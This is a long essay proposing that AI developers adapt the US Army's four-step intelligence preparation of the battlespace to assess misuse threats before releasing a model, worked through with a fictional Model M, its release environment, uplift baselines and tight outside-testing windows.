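# Using intelligence preparation of the battlespace to map misuse threats before an AI model is released

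## What intelligence preparation of the battlespace is

Intelligence preparation of the battlespace (IPB) is a method that military staffs use to work out how an enemy and its surroundings could affect an operation. In four steps, the staff defines the environment, describes how it affects both sides, evaluates the enemy, and works out what the enemy may do. Commanders use the results to plan. A company about to release an AI model has a similar planning problem. It needs to know who might misuse the model, how, and for what purpose, while it can still change the terms of the release.

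The US Army writes "battlefield" where the Marine Corps writes "battlespace". The Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (ATP 2-01.3, 2019, amended January 2021) defines IPB as the systematic analysis of the enemy, terrain, weather and civil considerations in an area of interest to determine how they will affect operations. Civil considerations are the people, institutions and infrastructure that both sides have to work around. The area of interest is the wider area from which a commander needs information because events there could affect the outcome.

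Soldiers do a rough version of intelligence preparation of the battlespace without a manual. The U.S. Army's earlier handbook, *FM 34-130*, gives the example of a rifleman who considers what the enemy soldier in front of him might do and how the ground and weather affect them both. A division staff does the same thing on paper, using maps and tables and splitting up the work. The formal method is largely a set of rules for that paperwork.

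### The four steps and their products

In step 1, the U.S. Army staff sets the boundaries of its analysis. The operational environment is the sum of the conditions, circumstances and influences that affect the use of capabilities and the commander's decisions. Because that could include almost anything, the staff marks out the commander's area of operations, the area of influence (where the commander can directly affect events) and the area of interest. It then identifies the characteristics of those areas that matter for the mission and lists what it does not yet know about them. Once the commander approves that list of gaps, it becomes the first set of intelligence requirements and guides what the staff collects. If the staff picks the wrong characteristics, it will focus its collection in the wrong places.

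In step 2 the staff describes the effects of the battlespace's characteristics. For example, a river is a characteristic, and one of its effects might be to confine tanks to two bridges. The products are mostly map overlays and tables, including terrain effects matrices, weather charts and overlays of civil considerations. The central product is the modified combined obstacle overlay. Bagley's *From Intelligence to Effects* describes it as a picture of the militarily significant features of an area, such as obstacles and key terrain. The overlay also helps planners find the corridors along which either side could move. Where facts are missing, the staff makes assumptions, and it has to make sure the commander knows which conclusions rest on them.

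Step 3 is about the enemy alone. The staff describes how the threat organises itself, what it is capable of and how it prefers to operate, and draws this up as a threat template. The U.S. Army handbook has the clearest account of what makes the template distinctive: it depicts how the threat operates when the environment does not constrain it. Alongside the template the staff writes capability statements and a list of high-value targets, meaning the assets that the threat needs if its plan is to succeed. Against a familiar enemy much of this already sits in a database. Against a new one, the staff has to build the database and the template together. (Where there is no enemy at all, as in a natural disaster, the Army accepts that the work on terrain, weather and civilians may be enough to plan from.)

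In step 4, the staff works out which objectives the threat is likely to pursue and which courses of action are open to it, given what it would like to do and what the ground, weather and population allow. For each course of action, the staff produces a situation template, which is the threat template adjusted for the environment. It also produces an event template and matrix, which record where and when particular activity would show which course the enemy has chosen. Each such observable item is an indicator. The U.S. Army wants every valid course of action on the list because if one is missing, nobody plans to collect the information that would reveal it, and the commander may be surprised.

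*Beyond the Grid*, a 2026 article by Cuff, Engdall and Neal in the Army's artillery bulletin, describes how an armoured brigade used the method to find places where artillery could set up during an exercise at the National Training Center in California. The team first analysed the ground. It excluded slopes steeper than 7 per cent, on which the brigade's own howitzers cannot operate, drew 750-metre buffers around the main supply routes, and removed the areas into which the brigade was not allowed to fire. That left more than 200 possible positions for the two sides. The team then added what it knew about the enemy, including where shells had been fired from and where they had landed, and began to plan its counterfire. The article does not report how many of the 200 positions the opposing force used, so although the example illustrates the procedure well, it is weak evidence that the procedure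 is accurate.

### A decision to serve, and constant revision

The staff does this work to help the commander choose a plan. In the U.S. Army handbook's planning process, officers take the enemy courses of action from step 4 and "fight" each one against each plan their own side is considering. They note which enemy course is most dangerous, rank the courses by probability, estimate each friendly plan's chance of success and recommend a plan to the commander. The ranking can change from one friendly plan to another, because the enemy's best move depends partly on the plan it faces. The same is true of a model release. An attacker who faces strict identity checks on one model may well turn to another, so a developer needs to rank the misuse routes again for each set of safeguards it considers.

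The Army treats the four steps of IPB as a continuous process. The staff refines its products throughout the operation as new information arrives, and the commander is supposed to decide from the latest version. This process can easily fail. In the California exercise, the intelligence analysts worked at one site and the counterfire cell at another. Cuff and colleagues report that the two sometimes targeted the same enemy position without knowing it, and that critical information often arrived too late to affect a decision. The analysis may have been sound, but it didn't reliably reach the people who needed it.

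### Thirty years of changing names

The Army had the method in nearly its present form by the early 1990s. The final draft of FM 34-130, the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (1993), dates from July of that year. Its four steps differ from today's mainly in wording, with the staff defining the "battlefield environment" and describing the "battlefield's effects". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint tactics, techniques, and procedures for joint intelligence preparation of the battlespace* (2000) later presented a version for operations that combine several services, using "battlespace" instead of "battlefield". The joint title no longer included "battlespace" by the time of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014). In the same year, the Army and the Marines issued a shared manual with both services' terms in its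 title, the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield/Battlespace* (2014).

In their manuals, the two services now use different names for the process. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2023) keeps the old name and matches FM 34-130's definition almost word for word, describing a continuous process of "analyzing the threat and environment in a specific geographic area". The Army renamed its 2019 manual without replacing it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024) keeps the number and the four steps but substitutes "operational environment" for "battlefield" throughout. Wade (2026), in *Change 1 (FM 3-0, 2025) SMARTupdate to AODS7*, a commercial study guide, lists this version as the manual's second change, dated January 2024.

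The versions are interchangeable for anyone borrowing the method, though there is some dispute about how much the new name matters. Bagley treats "battlefield" as the narrower idea, centred on the enemy, and credits the new version with adding civilian populations and politics. That seems overstated, because the 2019 definition already included civil considerations, and Cuff and colleagues quote the same definition under the new title.

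The idea of applying IPB to computers also goes back to at least around 2001, when Winterfeld argued in an article for a security certification that the Army should use it in the cyber domain. The 2019 manual has an appendix on doing so. Part of that appendix draws, with permission, on the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, an attack chain that lists the stages an attacker must complete to reach an objective. AI developers now use the same chain to think about misuse.

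### How developers assess a model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before releasing one, a developer usually runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do, including tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. To test for cyber misuse, the developer might have the model try to find and exploit software flaws. The developer then compares the results with limits it set in advance in a published policy, often called a frontier AI framework. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the forum's member firms do this. Every member has published such a framework, and all of these frameworks treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

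The most common kind of limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must do something more, such as add safeguards or restrict access. The Forum reproduces Amazon's cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it would help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta instead defines its thresholds by outcome, such as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice.

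A developer can instead base a threshold on the computing power used in training or on risk itself, stated as likelihood or severity. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but the Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably because nobody can estimate future risks well. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. They are based on what a model can do, so developers still need threat analysis to work out who would use it, against whom, and with what result.

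Under Amazon's wording, the help must go beyond what public research and tools already provide, a comparison used throughout the field. Uplift is the improvement in a threat actor's results from using the model, compared with using the tools already available. A threat actor is a person or group with the capability and intent to cause harm. Suppose novices with a search engine and ordinary software complete an attack task 20 per cent of the time, and novices who also have the model complete it 50 per cent of the time. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If the first group had managed 48 per cent, the uplift would be only 2 points, even though the second group's success rate would still be 50 per cent. Several thresholds require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that "significant" is ambiguous, so each developer still has to use its own judgement.

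The Forum finds that the frameworks converge on two cyber dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can conduct a whole attack with no human involved. The frameworks generally contain much less about highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model at first but could do the most harm with it.

How the developer releases the model also matters. Many companies run their models on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse, tighten safeguards and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, and the developer cannot recall or monitor the copies. If the analysis misses a threat before such a model is released, the developer may be unable to do much about it afterwards.

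### The four steps beside current threat modelling

AI developers' term for anticipating misuse is "threat modelling", which the Frontier Model Forum describes as adapted from cybersecurity and national security. It means identifying how various threat actors might use a model to cause harm and mapping the routes they could take. The Forum recommends seven components: applying established cybersecurity frameworks, stating key assumptions and variables, identifying threat scenarios, projecting how models could lead to harm, mapping contributing risk factors, considering whether to tie each threat model to particular capability evaluations, and keeping the threat models up to date.

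The table matches these components to the steps of IPB. The match is approximate because the Forum's list is a set of good practices in no strict order, whereas each step of IPB depends on the ones before it.

| IPB step | Product in Army doctrine | Matching component of threat modelling | What IPB would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the environment | Limits of the areas; significant characteristics; gaps in knowledge | State assumptions and variables, including which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope | A line between what the developer can change and what it can only watch; a list of gaps that directs research |
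| 2. Describe its effects | Overlays and effects tables | Map contributing risk factors, such as likely targets and common weaknesses | An account of how the same conditions help or hinder attackers and defenders |
| 3. Evaluate the threat | Threat templates; capability statements; high-value targets | Apply established frameworks; state the skills and resources of different actors | A separate template for each actor, drawn up before the environment comes in |
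| 4. Determine courses of action | Situation templates; event template and matrix | Identify scenarios; project how the model could lead to harm; tie threats to evaluations | A full, ranked set of courses of action, with indicators for telling them apart |
| All steps | Continuous refinement | Update threat models continuously | A named decision-maker who receives each revision |

Where the Forum's advice overlaps with the Army's method, the match is often close. The Forum suggests using established frameworks, naming the Cyber Kill Chain, which the Army also uses, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques observed in real cyberattacks. It recommends looking for bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker would most need a model's help, and directing safeguards there. The Army uses the same reasoning to identify high-value targets, which are the assets an enemy cannot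 do without. A commander can strike such a target, but a developer can usually only withhold help or watch for requests that suggest someone is trying to get past the bottleneck.

As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, threat modelling typically starts from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and works back to the actor, the technique and the vulnerability. IPB instead starts from the environment and the enemy and works forward to the courses of action they permit. Working back from catastrophe is efficient, and it suits frameworks whose stated purpose is to address extreme risk. But an analyst who starts from a blackout will mostly find actors who want to cause one. Working forward is more likely to identify actors with more modest aims, whether one or many. The Forum leaves open how to count uplift that accumulates across many novices, none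 of whom does anything catastrophic alone.

Keeping the threat template separate from the situation template would probably also save work. The Forum's scenarios each combine the actor, the vulnerability, the technique, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact in one narrative. If the environment changes, for example because a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, the developer has to recheck every narrative. With separate templates, it can keep its description of the actor and redo only the adjustment for the environment. The event matrix would help too, because analysts would have to write down before release what they would expect to see if a given course of action were under way. Developers already monitor for abuse, and the Forum mentions closer monitoring of certain outputs as one possible response to a threat. IPB would link each item on the watch list to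 a particular course of action.

IPB assumes an enemy that somebody has already studied. An army can often name the formation opposite and look up its equipment, but a developer before release is dealing with people who have not yet touched the model and may not yet have thought of misusing it. The U.S. Army handbook does allow for new and little-known threats, but the templates are then only as good as the evidence the staff can gather in the time available, and a neat template can hide how thin that evidence is. Writing a full set of courses of action for every plausible actor is also a lot of work for a team that may have only weeks, and some of that work will concern harms too small to affect any release.

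Thinking in scenarios is also part of official guidance for AI developers. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to developing risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify in their most advanced models. The risks specified in the code include cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the United States, anticipating misuse is the first objective in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, whose second version appeared in January 2025.

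Applying IPB to the release of an AI model is best understood as a proposal that combines existing practices. Developers already use attack chains, actor profiles, scenarios and capability tests. The Army does such work in a set order and usually addresses the result to one person who must make a decision. That person would first need the staff to set a boundary between the parts of the world around the model that the developer controls and those it can only monitor.

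## Defining the environment of a model release

The Army commander sets the limits of the area of interest, with advice from the intelligence and operations staffs, because the commander will have to choose a plan. A developer should likewise name one person to decide on the release, someone with the authority to refuse it, such as the chief executive.

The staff should write down that person's options before it collects anything, because they determine which information is worth having. The options are usually to release the model as planned, add safeguards, restrict access or delay. Developers also combine them. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields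 can apply for Mythos. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI staged its release, limiting the model at first to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities.

Model M is a fictional example with invented figures. Its developer runs M on its own servers and plans to offer it as a chat service, through an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model), and as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. The chief executive must decide in 30 days and wants the analysis to cover the first 12 months after release.

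### The three areas

An Army commander's area of operations should be large enough for the force to accomplish its mission and protect itself. For a model release, the area of operations consists of the products through which the developer offers the model, the countries where it is available and the customers who can use it. A higher headquarters normally assigns a unit its area of operations, but a developer chooses its own and can make it smaller by restricting access.

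The area of influence is what the commander can directly affect, which for a developer means access, safeguards and monitoring. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer of a closed model can also shut it down after release. M's developer can close a fraudster's account today, but getting a software flaw fixed sooner is outside its area of influence because it can only ask the software company to do so.

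The U.S. Army advises against an area of operations much larger than the area of influence, and M's developer could apply that test to each product. The developer controls the chat service almost entirely. With the coding agent, it sees the requests that reach M but may not see what the resulting programs do on a customer's computer. Some API customers may also resell access to people the developer doesn't know. In both cases, the developer would be operating where it has little influence, which is a reason to add controls or limit what it offers.

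The area of interest extends further, to anything that could affect the outcome. The Army includes a neutral country if its political decisions could affect the mission or if some of its people support the enemy. For M, the area of interest includes rival models, existing attack tools, criminal markets, likely targets and the governments that regulate AI. Geography does little to limit this area because, according to the Army's appendix on cyberspace, a threat there can come from anywhere in the world. M's developer has to limit it by time and by relevance to the decision instead.

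### Setting the time horizon

The Army bases the area of interest on the length of the mission and the mobility of the threat. For a two-day mission, the area must include every enemy force that could affect the mission within two days. An enemy battalion 300 kilometres away would need 100 hours to arrive on foot at the manual's planning speed of 3 kilometres an hour, so it could not arrive in time. In vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour, it could arrive in ten hours.

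For a model release, the length of the mission is the time until the developer expects to make the release decision again. Mobility is the time a threat actor would need to get access, learn to use the model and complete an attack. Someone might set up a simple fraud in days, but a project that requires laboratory work could take many months. If the slowest serious harm takes nine months, an assessment that covers only three months would miss it even if the attacker started on release day.

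Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November 2026, so M may well have several successors before its twelve-month horizon ends. The longer period still makes sense because an attack that begins with M can continue after a newer model replaces it.

Actors can also move to other models. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lag behind frontier closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds for M, attackers will get a comparable model that nobody monitors sometime in the second half of the horizon, and M's safeguards will then matter less for anyone who can run that model. The lag can be much shorter for a particular skill. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models on a test of practical knowledge relevant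 to biological weapons. M's developer should therefore check for comparable open-weight models from the first month.

M's team could plan for the later months the way the Army plans for weather. Army staffs use climate records when an operation is more than ten days away and forecasts when it is closer. Similarly, the team could name particular rivals and criminal campaigns for the first few weeks, then rely on past rates of abuse for the rest of the year.

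An open-weight release has no end date, because people can keep sharing the parameters and removing the safeguards. The developer could stop its analysis once other tools offer the same help, but it can't know in advance when that will be. Fixed review dates are more practical, although the developer can do little with what it learns.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Area of operations | Products, countries and customers that the developer chooses | Anywhere someone can run a copy |
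| Area of influence before release | Access, safeguards, monitoring and timing | Training, built-in safeguards, and whether and when to publish |
| Area of influence after release | Filters, usage limits, account closures and withdrawal | Almost none; the developer can warn people and help defenders |
| What the developer can observe | Requests and patterns of use, though not everything customers do with the results | Public reports and whatever modified versions people publish |
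| Area of interest | Rival models, attack tools, likely targets and governments | The same, plus modified copies and the services that host them |
| Time horizon | Until the next planned decision; 12 months for M | No end date; fixed review dates |
| If the analysis misses a threat | The developer can tighten access or withdraw the model, but cannot undo earlier harm | The developer cannot recall the copies |

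Zhang acknowledges that this two-way division is crude, because access ranges from internal use to unrestricted download. Theft of the parameters could have much the same effect as publishing them, so the analysis of a hosted model depends partly on how well its developer guards them.

### One map or several

The Army allows a staff to divide the area of interest into ground, air, subterranean and cyberspace components. Each needs different information and has different limits. The staff may later have to combine them, for example by stacking transparent overlays.

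A release team could make separate threat maps for cyberattacks, for influence operations and fraud, and for weapons development. These areas need different experts and run on different timetables. For example, an election date might set the schedule for the work on influence operations, while the cyber work depends on how quickly organisations fix known flaws. Separate maps also let a developer limit who sees sensitive details about weapons. A single map is probably better for a small team with a narrow release, since combining several takes time.

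Analysts working from separate maps can miss a threat when one group appears on two of them. Suppose a gang uses M both to write convincing emails and to adapt the password-stealing software. The fraud analysts might consider the emails a minor problem, and the cyber analysts might think the same of the software, even though the two together make up a complete operation. To catch such cases, M's analysts should use the same names for actors, products, safeguards and dates on every map, then look for entries that recur. They should do this well before day 30, because the chief executive is making one decision about M, and a safeguard added for one domain will affect the others.

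### What to study and what to leave out

Within these limits, the staff briefly reviews each characteristic of the environment and picks out the significant ones for further study. In the Army's sample briefing, these include pine woods, morning fog that can last two hours after sunrise, and a single water treatment plant for the whole region. The staff leaves the detailed obstacle overlay and the threat template for later steps. A list for M would include the agent's ability to run programs and the identity checks on new accounts, but the skills and resources of people who might misuse M would come later.

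A staff can waste time here by studying things that don't affect the decision. M's analysts might spend ten of their 30 days cataloguing ransomware gangs by nationality. That work would be useless for this decision if the chief executive would choose the same option whatever they found. The analysts can check this in advance by writing down which option each possible finding would lead to. If the option is always the same, they should drop the question.

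The Army also worries that a feature the staff overlooked will surprise them. Suppose M's team studies the accounts it sells directly and forgets about resellers. After release, the developer bans a group of fraudsters, who return through a reseller whose customers all appear under one account. The Army's cyberspace appendix describes this general pattern, in which several people can share one online persona and one person can use several.

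A team looking only for attackers could also overlook government action. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the order came ten days after President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary review process. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, so the company had some warning. Even so, a developer whose plan depends on keeping a model available needs to include governments in its area of interest.

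A shorter list of features saves time but makes surprise more likely. The Army's compromise is to look briefly at everything and closely at a few things. This seems sensible, though it still relies on someone recognising a significant feature at a glance.

### Gaps, assumptions and requests

The staff then compares what it needs to know with what it already has. In one of the Army's examples, a brigade preparing for a humanitarian mission identifies five armed militias but finds nothing about them in its own files or those of its headquarters. Other agencies know roughly how large the militias are and what weapons they have, but not whether they have air defences. The intelligence officer asks for more intelligence on them. Because it will arrive too late for the initial analysis, the officer uses facts and assumptions to work out what the militias might do, then updates the analysis as information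 comes in.

M's team can do the same. Some of its requests will go to people who may already have the answer, such as the abuse team that handled the previous model. Others will need new work, such as a trial to test whether M helps novices. Each request should have a deadline and an assumption to use if no answer arrives. Some gaps will remain no matter how much time the team has. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

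### How much time outsiders get

Outside testers can close some of these gaps, but they often get less time than official guidance recommends. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, build custom test software or repeat failed tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that API access to a model has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

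More recent cases are mixed. Before the September 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.1, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. For Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR was studying whether the models could automate AI research, so these cases are evidence about access, not misuse.

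A developer can gain time by starting earlier. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November (METR, 2026). But METR tested an early snapshot, and a model can change before release. Continuous access would avoid the problem of a fixed window. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", company laptops and desks in its offices.

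In the United States, the government's pre-release period is at most 30 days and depends on the developer's agreement. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places this period before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", so it may end well before the public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is hard to tell how the arrangement works in practice, because the White House finalised its framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

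British access has been uncertain too. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 11 October, the Trump administration had reportedly dropped its request that developers withhold models from the institute before release (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). A developer can't safely assume that a government tester will be available on a particular date.

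These periods leave little spare time in M's schedule. If day 1 is a Monday, 20 business days of testing end on day 26, leaving four days to interpret the results and change the safeguards. A 30-day government review would use up the whole period before M could go even to trusted partners. M's developer therefore settles for a ten-day outside test, accepting that the testers will mostly rely on methods they already have.

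### The environment statement for Model M

On day 1, the team gives the chief executive a one-page statement that covers M after release. It leaves out accidents during testing and internal use because they can happen without a hostile user.

| Status | Statement | Basis or next action |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The chief executive decides on day 30 whether to release M as planned, add safeguards, restrict access or delay | The horizon is 12 months, with a review every three months |
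| Setting | Area of operations: chat, API and coding agent in 40 countries | The chief executive can remove a product or country |
| Setting | Area of influence: identity checks, filters, usage limits, monitoring, account closures and withdrawal | The developer can withdraw M within a day |
| Setting | Area of interest: rival models, attack tools, criminal markets, likely targets and governments | Separate cyber, information and weapons maps; the team combines them on day 20 |
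| Fact | The previous model has 2 million chat users and 20,000 API customers | Company records |
| Fact | The developer closed 900 accounts for misuse last year, 600 of them on the API | Abuse team's records |
| Fact | The developer keeps request logs for 30 days | Company policy; slower campaigns may be hard to trace |
| Assumption | A comparable open-weight model will appear between months 6 and 12 | Epoch AI's estimate of the lag; check monthly |
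| Assumption | Nobody will steal M's parameters | Security team's judgement; if wrong, treat M as open-weight |
| Assumption | No government will order M's withdrawal | No order so far; legal team checks weekly |
| Gap | How much does M help novices carry out cyberattacks, compared with existing tools? | Outside test on days 2 to 15; without an answer, assume the help is significant |
| Gap | How many API customers resell access? | Ask the sales team by day 5; without an answer, treat every large account as a possible reseller |
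| Gap | What can the developer see of the coding agent's activity on customers' computers? | Ask the engineers by day 5; without an answer, assume it sees only the requests |
| Gap | How quickly do likely targets fix known software flaws? | Ask security agencies by day 12; without an answer, assume months |

The fallback assumptions are deliberately cautious, so unanswered questions will lead the chief executive towards tighter controls, which would also keep M from defenders and ordinary customers. The chief executive may reasonably prefer a less cautious assumption, but should then record the change and why it was made, so that the team knows what to check first if M's release goes badly.

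## Describing how the environment affects misuse

M's environment statement only lists what surrounds the model. In step 2, the staff works out how each significant feature would help or hinder each side. To help a brigade commander plan, an intelligence officer in one U.S. Army example warns that the ground ahead will force the attack into corridors only wide enough for a platoon, so the units won't be able to support one another. The same ground suits an enemy who relies on obstacles and small anti-tank ambushes.

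### Terrain, weather and civilians

Army staffs analyze ground under five headings, called the military aspects of terrain. Observation and fields of fire are what a force can see and hit from a given position. Avenues of approach are the routes an attacker can take to an objective. Key terrain is any place that would give a marked advantage to whichever side held it. Obstacles disrupt, turn, fix or block a force's movement. Cover protects soldiers from fire and concealment hides them, so a bunker in plain sight offers cover but no concealment.

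The staff also grades the ground as unrestricted, restricted or severely restricted. The grade depends on who is moving, because a wood that delays armoured vehicles may barely slow infantry. Small effects can also add up, so vehicles may manage a gentle slope or a fairly dense forest but not both at once. An obstacle works properly only if someone is watching it and can fire on it, but even an undefended one may push attackers together where they are easier to find.

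For weather, the staff uses critical values, which mark where a condition starts to matter. In the Army's sample chart, wind is favourable for airborne operations below 10 knots and unfavourable above 13.

The six categories of civil considerations are areas, structures, capabilities, organisations, people and events. These sometimes matter more than the enemy. For example, the Army accepts that when the threat is an insurgency in a failing state, the condition of the government may be more significant than the insurgents. A town's main market can be key terrain because whoever controls it can shut down the local economy.

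The terrain effects matrix summarizes the terrain analysis in a table with one row for each aspect. The Army's sample, for a stretch of desert, records that troops can see for 3 to 5 kilometres and that a dam is the enemy's main objective. It also recommends one approach over the others, because the brigade could get within weapons range there before the defenders saw it. A release team should add a recommendation too.

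### From ground to networks

The Army keeps all five headings for cyberspace, which it divides into three layers. The physical network layer consists of equipment such as cables, routers and servers. The logical network layer includes the websites, addresses, software and protocols that run on that equipment. The cyber-persona layer consists of the online identities that people use.

In the Army's worked example, a hacker called Nefarious31 operates from an internet café in a fictional town. The café's open Wi-Fi is the main avenue of approach, but the staff grades it as severely restricted because it is so slow. The regional internet provider is key terrain because the area's power, radio and television depend on it. Firewalls and encryption protect the power substation. A firewall can count as both an obstacle and cover.

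Friendly and enemy forces in cyberspace can also occupy the same key terrain without knowing about each other. This is normal for an AI model. M's servers might help a hospital repair its software while helping someone else break into it.

The Army treats cyberspace as part of an information environment with physical, informational and cognitive dimensions. The physical dimension includes people, computers and newspapers. The informational dimension concerns how people collect, store, send and protect information, and the cognitive dimension covers the minds of those who receive information and act on it. A network map would leave out the cognitive dimension, but a fraudster who imitates a manager's voice depends on what an employee is willing to believe. M's team covers audiences and platforms in its separate information map.

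The table turns each heading into a question that a release team could try to answer.

| Aspect | Example from the Army's work on cyberspace | Question about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and fields of fire | Which parts of a network each side can see | What can the developer and likely targets observe, and can they act on it in time? |
| Avenues of approach | Access points and paths into a network | How can someone get this kind of help, including from tools that already exist? |
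| Key terrain | Equipment or data that a mission depends on | Which services do many attacks, or many victims, depend on? |
| Obstacles | Firewalls, passwords, encryption and data limits | Which obstacles still cost an attacker time once a model is helping? |
| Cover and concealment | False identities, proxies and busy traffic | How could misuse pass for ordinary work? |
| Civil considerations | Internet providers, electricity supply, activist hackers | Who else would a restriction affect, and which events could change the picture? |

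The Army's rules about obstacles apply well to AI misuse. A limit on the number of requests per account does little if nobody watches for one person opening fifty accounts. An identity check may turn attackers towards a reseller without blocking them, and the developer needs to know which it has done. Obstacles that consist mainly of tedious work are probably the most vulnerable to a capable model. With such a model, a fraudster no longer needs a fluent speaker to write each email, but still has to get the money out of a bank.

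### The baseline for uplift

Existing tools set the baseline for uplift. If an attacker can already reach the objective another way, a new model matters only to the extent that it is faster, cheaper or more reliable. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle when it defines marginal risk as the threats that frontier AI introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods".

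The size of the uplift therefore depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose novices complete an attack task 20 per cent of the time with a search engine and ordinary software, 45 per cent of the time if they also have the best open-weight model, and 52 per cent of the time if they have M as well. M's uplift is 7 percentage points if the comparison includes the open-weight model and 32 points if it doesn't. The smaller figure is right only if novices could and would use the open-weight model. Some may lack the hardware to run it or the skill to remove its safeguards, so the team needs evidence about what people use as well as what they could download.

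If M's developer includes its own previous model in the baseline, it should also report a comparison that leaves that model out. The previous model is inside the area of influence because the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. Without the second comparison, the developer could use the risk from its previous model to excuse the risk from M.

Measuring each model against a rising baseline can also hide a growing danger. If five successive models each add 7 points, novices' success rate rises from 20 to 55 per cent, though no single release looks alarming. The team should therefore report the success rate alongside the uplift. The uplift shows the chief executive how much difference this release makes, and the success rate shows how much help defenders need, whoever releases the next model.

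M's outside test starts on day 2, so the team has to choose the comparison tools on day 1, before finishing the rest of step 2. The team gives the comparison group a search engine, ordinary attack software and the best open-weight model available, and asks the testers to also report results without the open-weight model.

### Other adaptations to cyberspace

Several people adapted the method to computer networks before the Army published its 2019 appendix. Zel Technologies developed a version for analysts of the "information battlespace" in a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2003, *Intelligence Preparation of the Information Battlespace (IPIB)* described this version, which built on the traditional Army and joint manuals.

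Lemay, Knight and Fernandez, in *Intelligence Preparation of the Cyber Environment (IPCE)*, changed the categories more. They argue that the usual planning tools in cyber defence give only limited guidance for operational decisions. They analyse users, traffic and the network environment instead of weather and terrain. This is useful because users and traffic, unlike cables, vary from hour to hour. Their case study illustrates how widely these features differ between systems, which is a reason to distrust any single description of "the cyber environment".

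Others adapted the method for different users. Kime (2016) adapted it for a company's cyber threat intelligence team, whose managers approve and fund the questions it investigates. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (2015) designed its version for operational resilience, and its process begins with the "voice of the environment", which includes social and political conditions. Both settings are closer to a developer's situation than a brigade headquarters is. However, a company defending its own network owns the environment it analyzes, while M's developer owns a tool that someone might use to attack networks, most of which belong to other people.

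In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) don't use IPB, but they distinguish attacks on a model from attacks that use a model against the rest of the world, and recommend cataloguing both. They also want the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to assess how frontier AI could affect the ten most vulnerable National Critical Functions. A developer could use such an assessment as a list of key terrain. They suggest repeating the assessment at least once every one to two years, which now looks far too slow.

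### When testing changes the map

Terrain usually changes slowly and doesn't favour either army by itself, since a ridge helps whoever holds it. The Army still treats terrain analysis as continual because changes in the environment can alter its conclusions. Inspecting a fortress doesn't normally weaken it, but testing a capable model can have nearly that effect.

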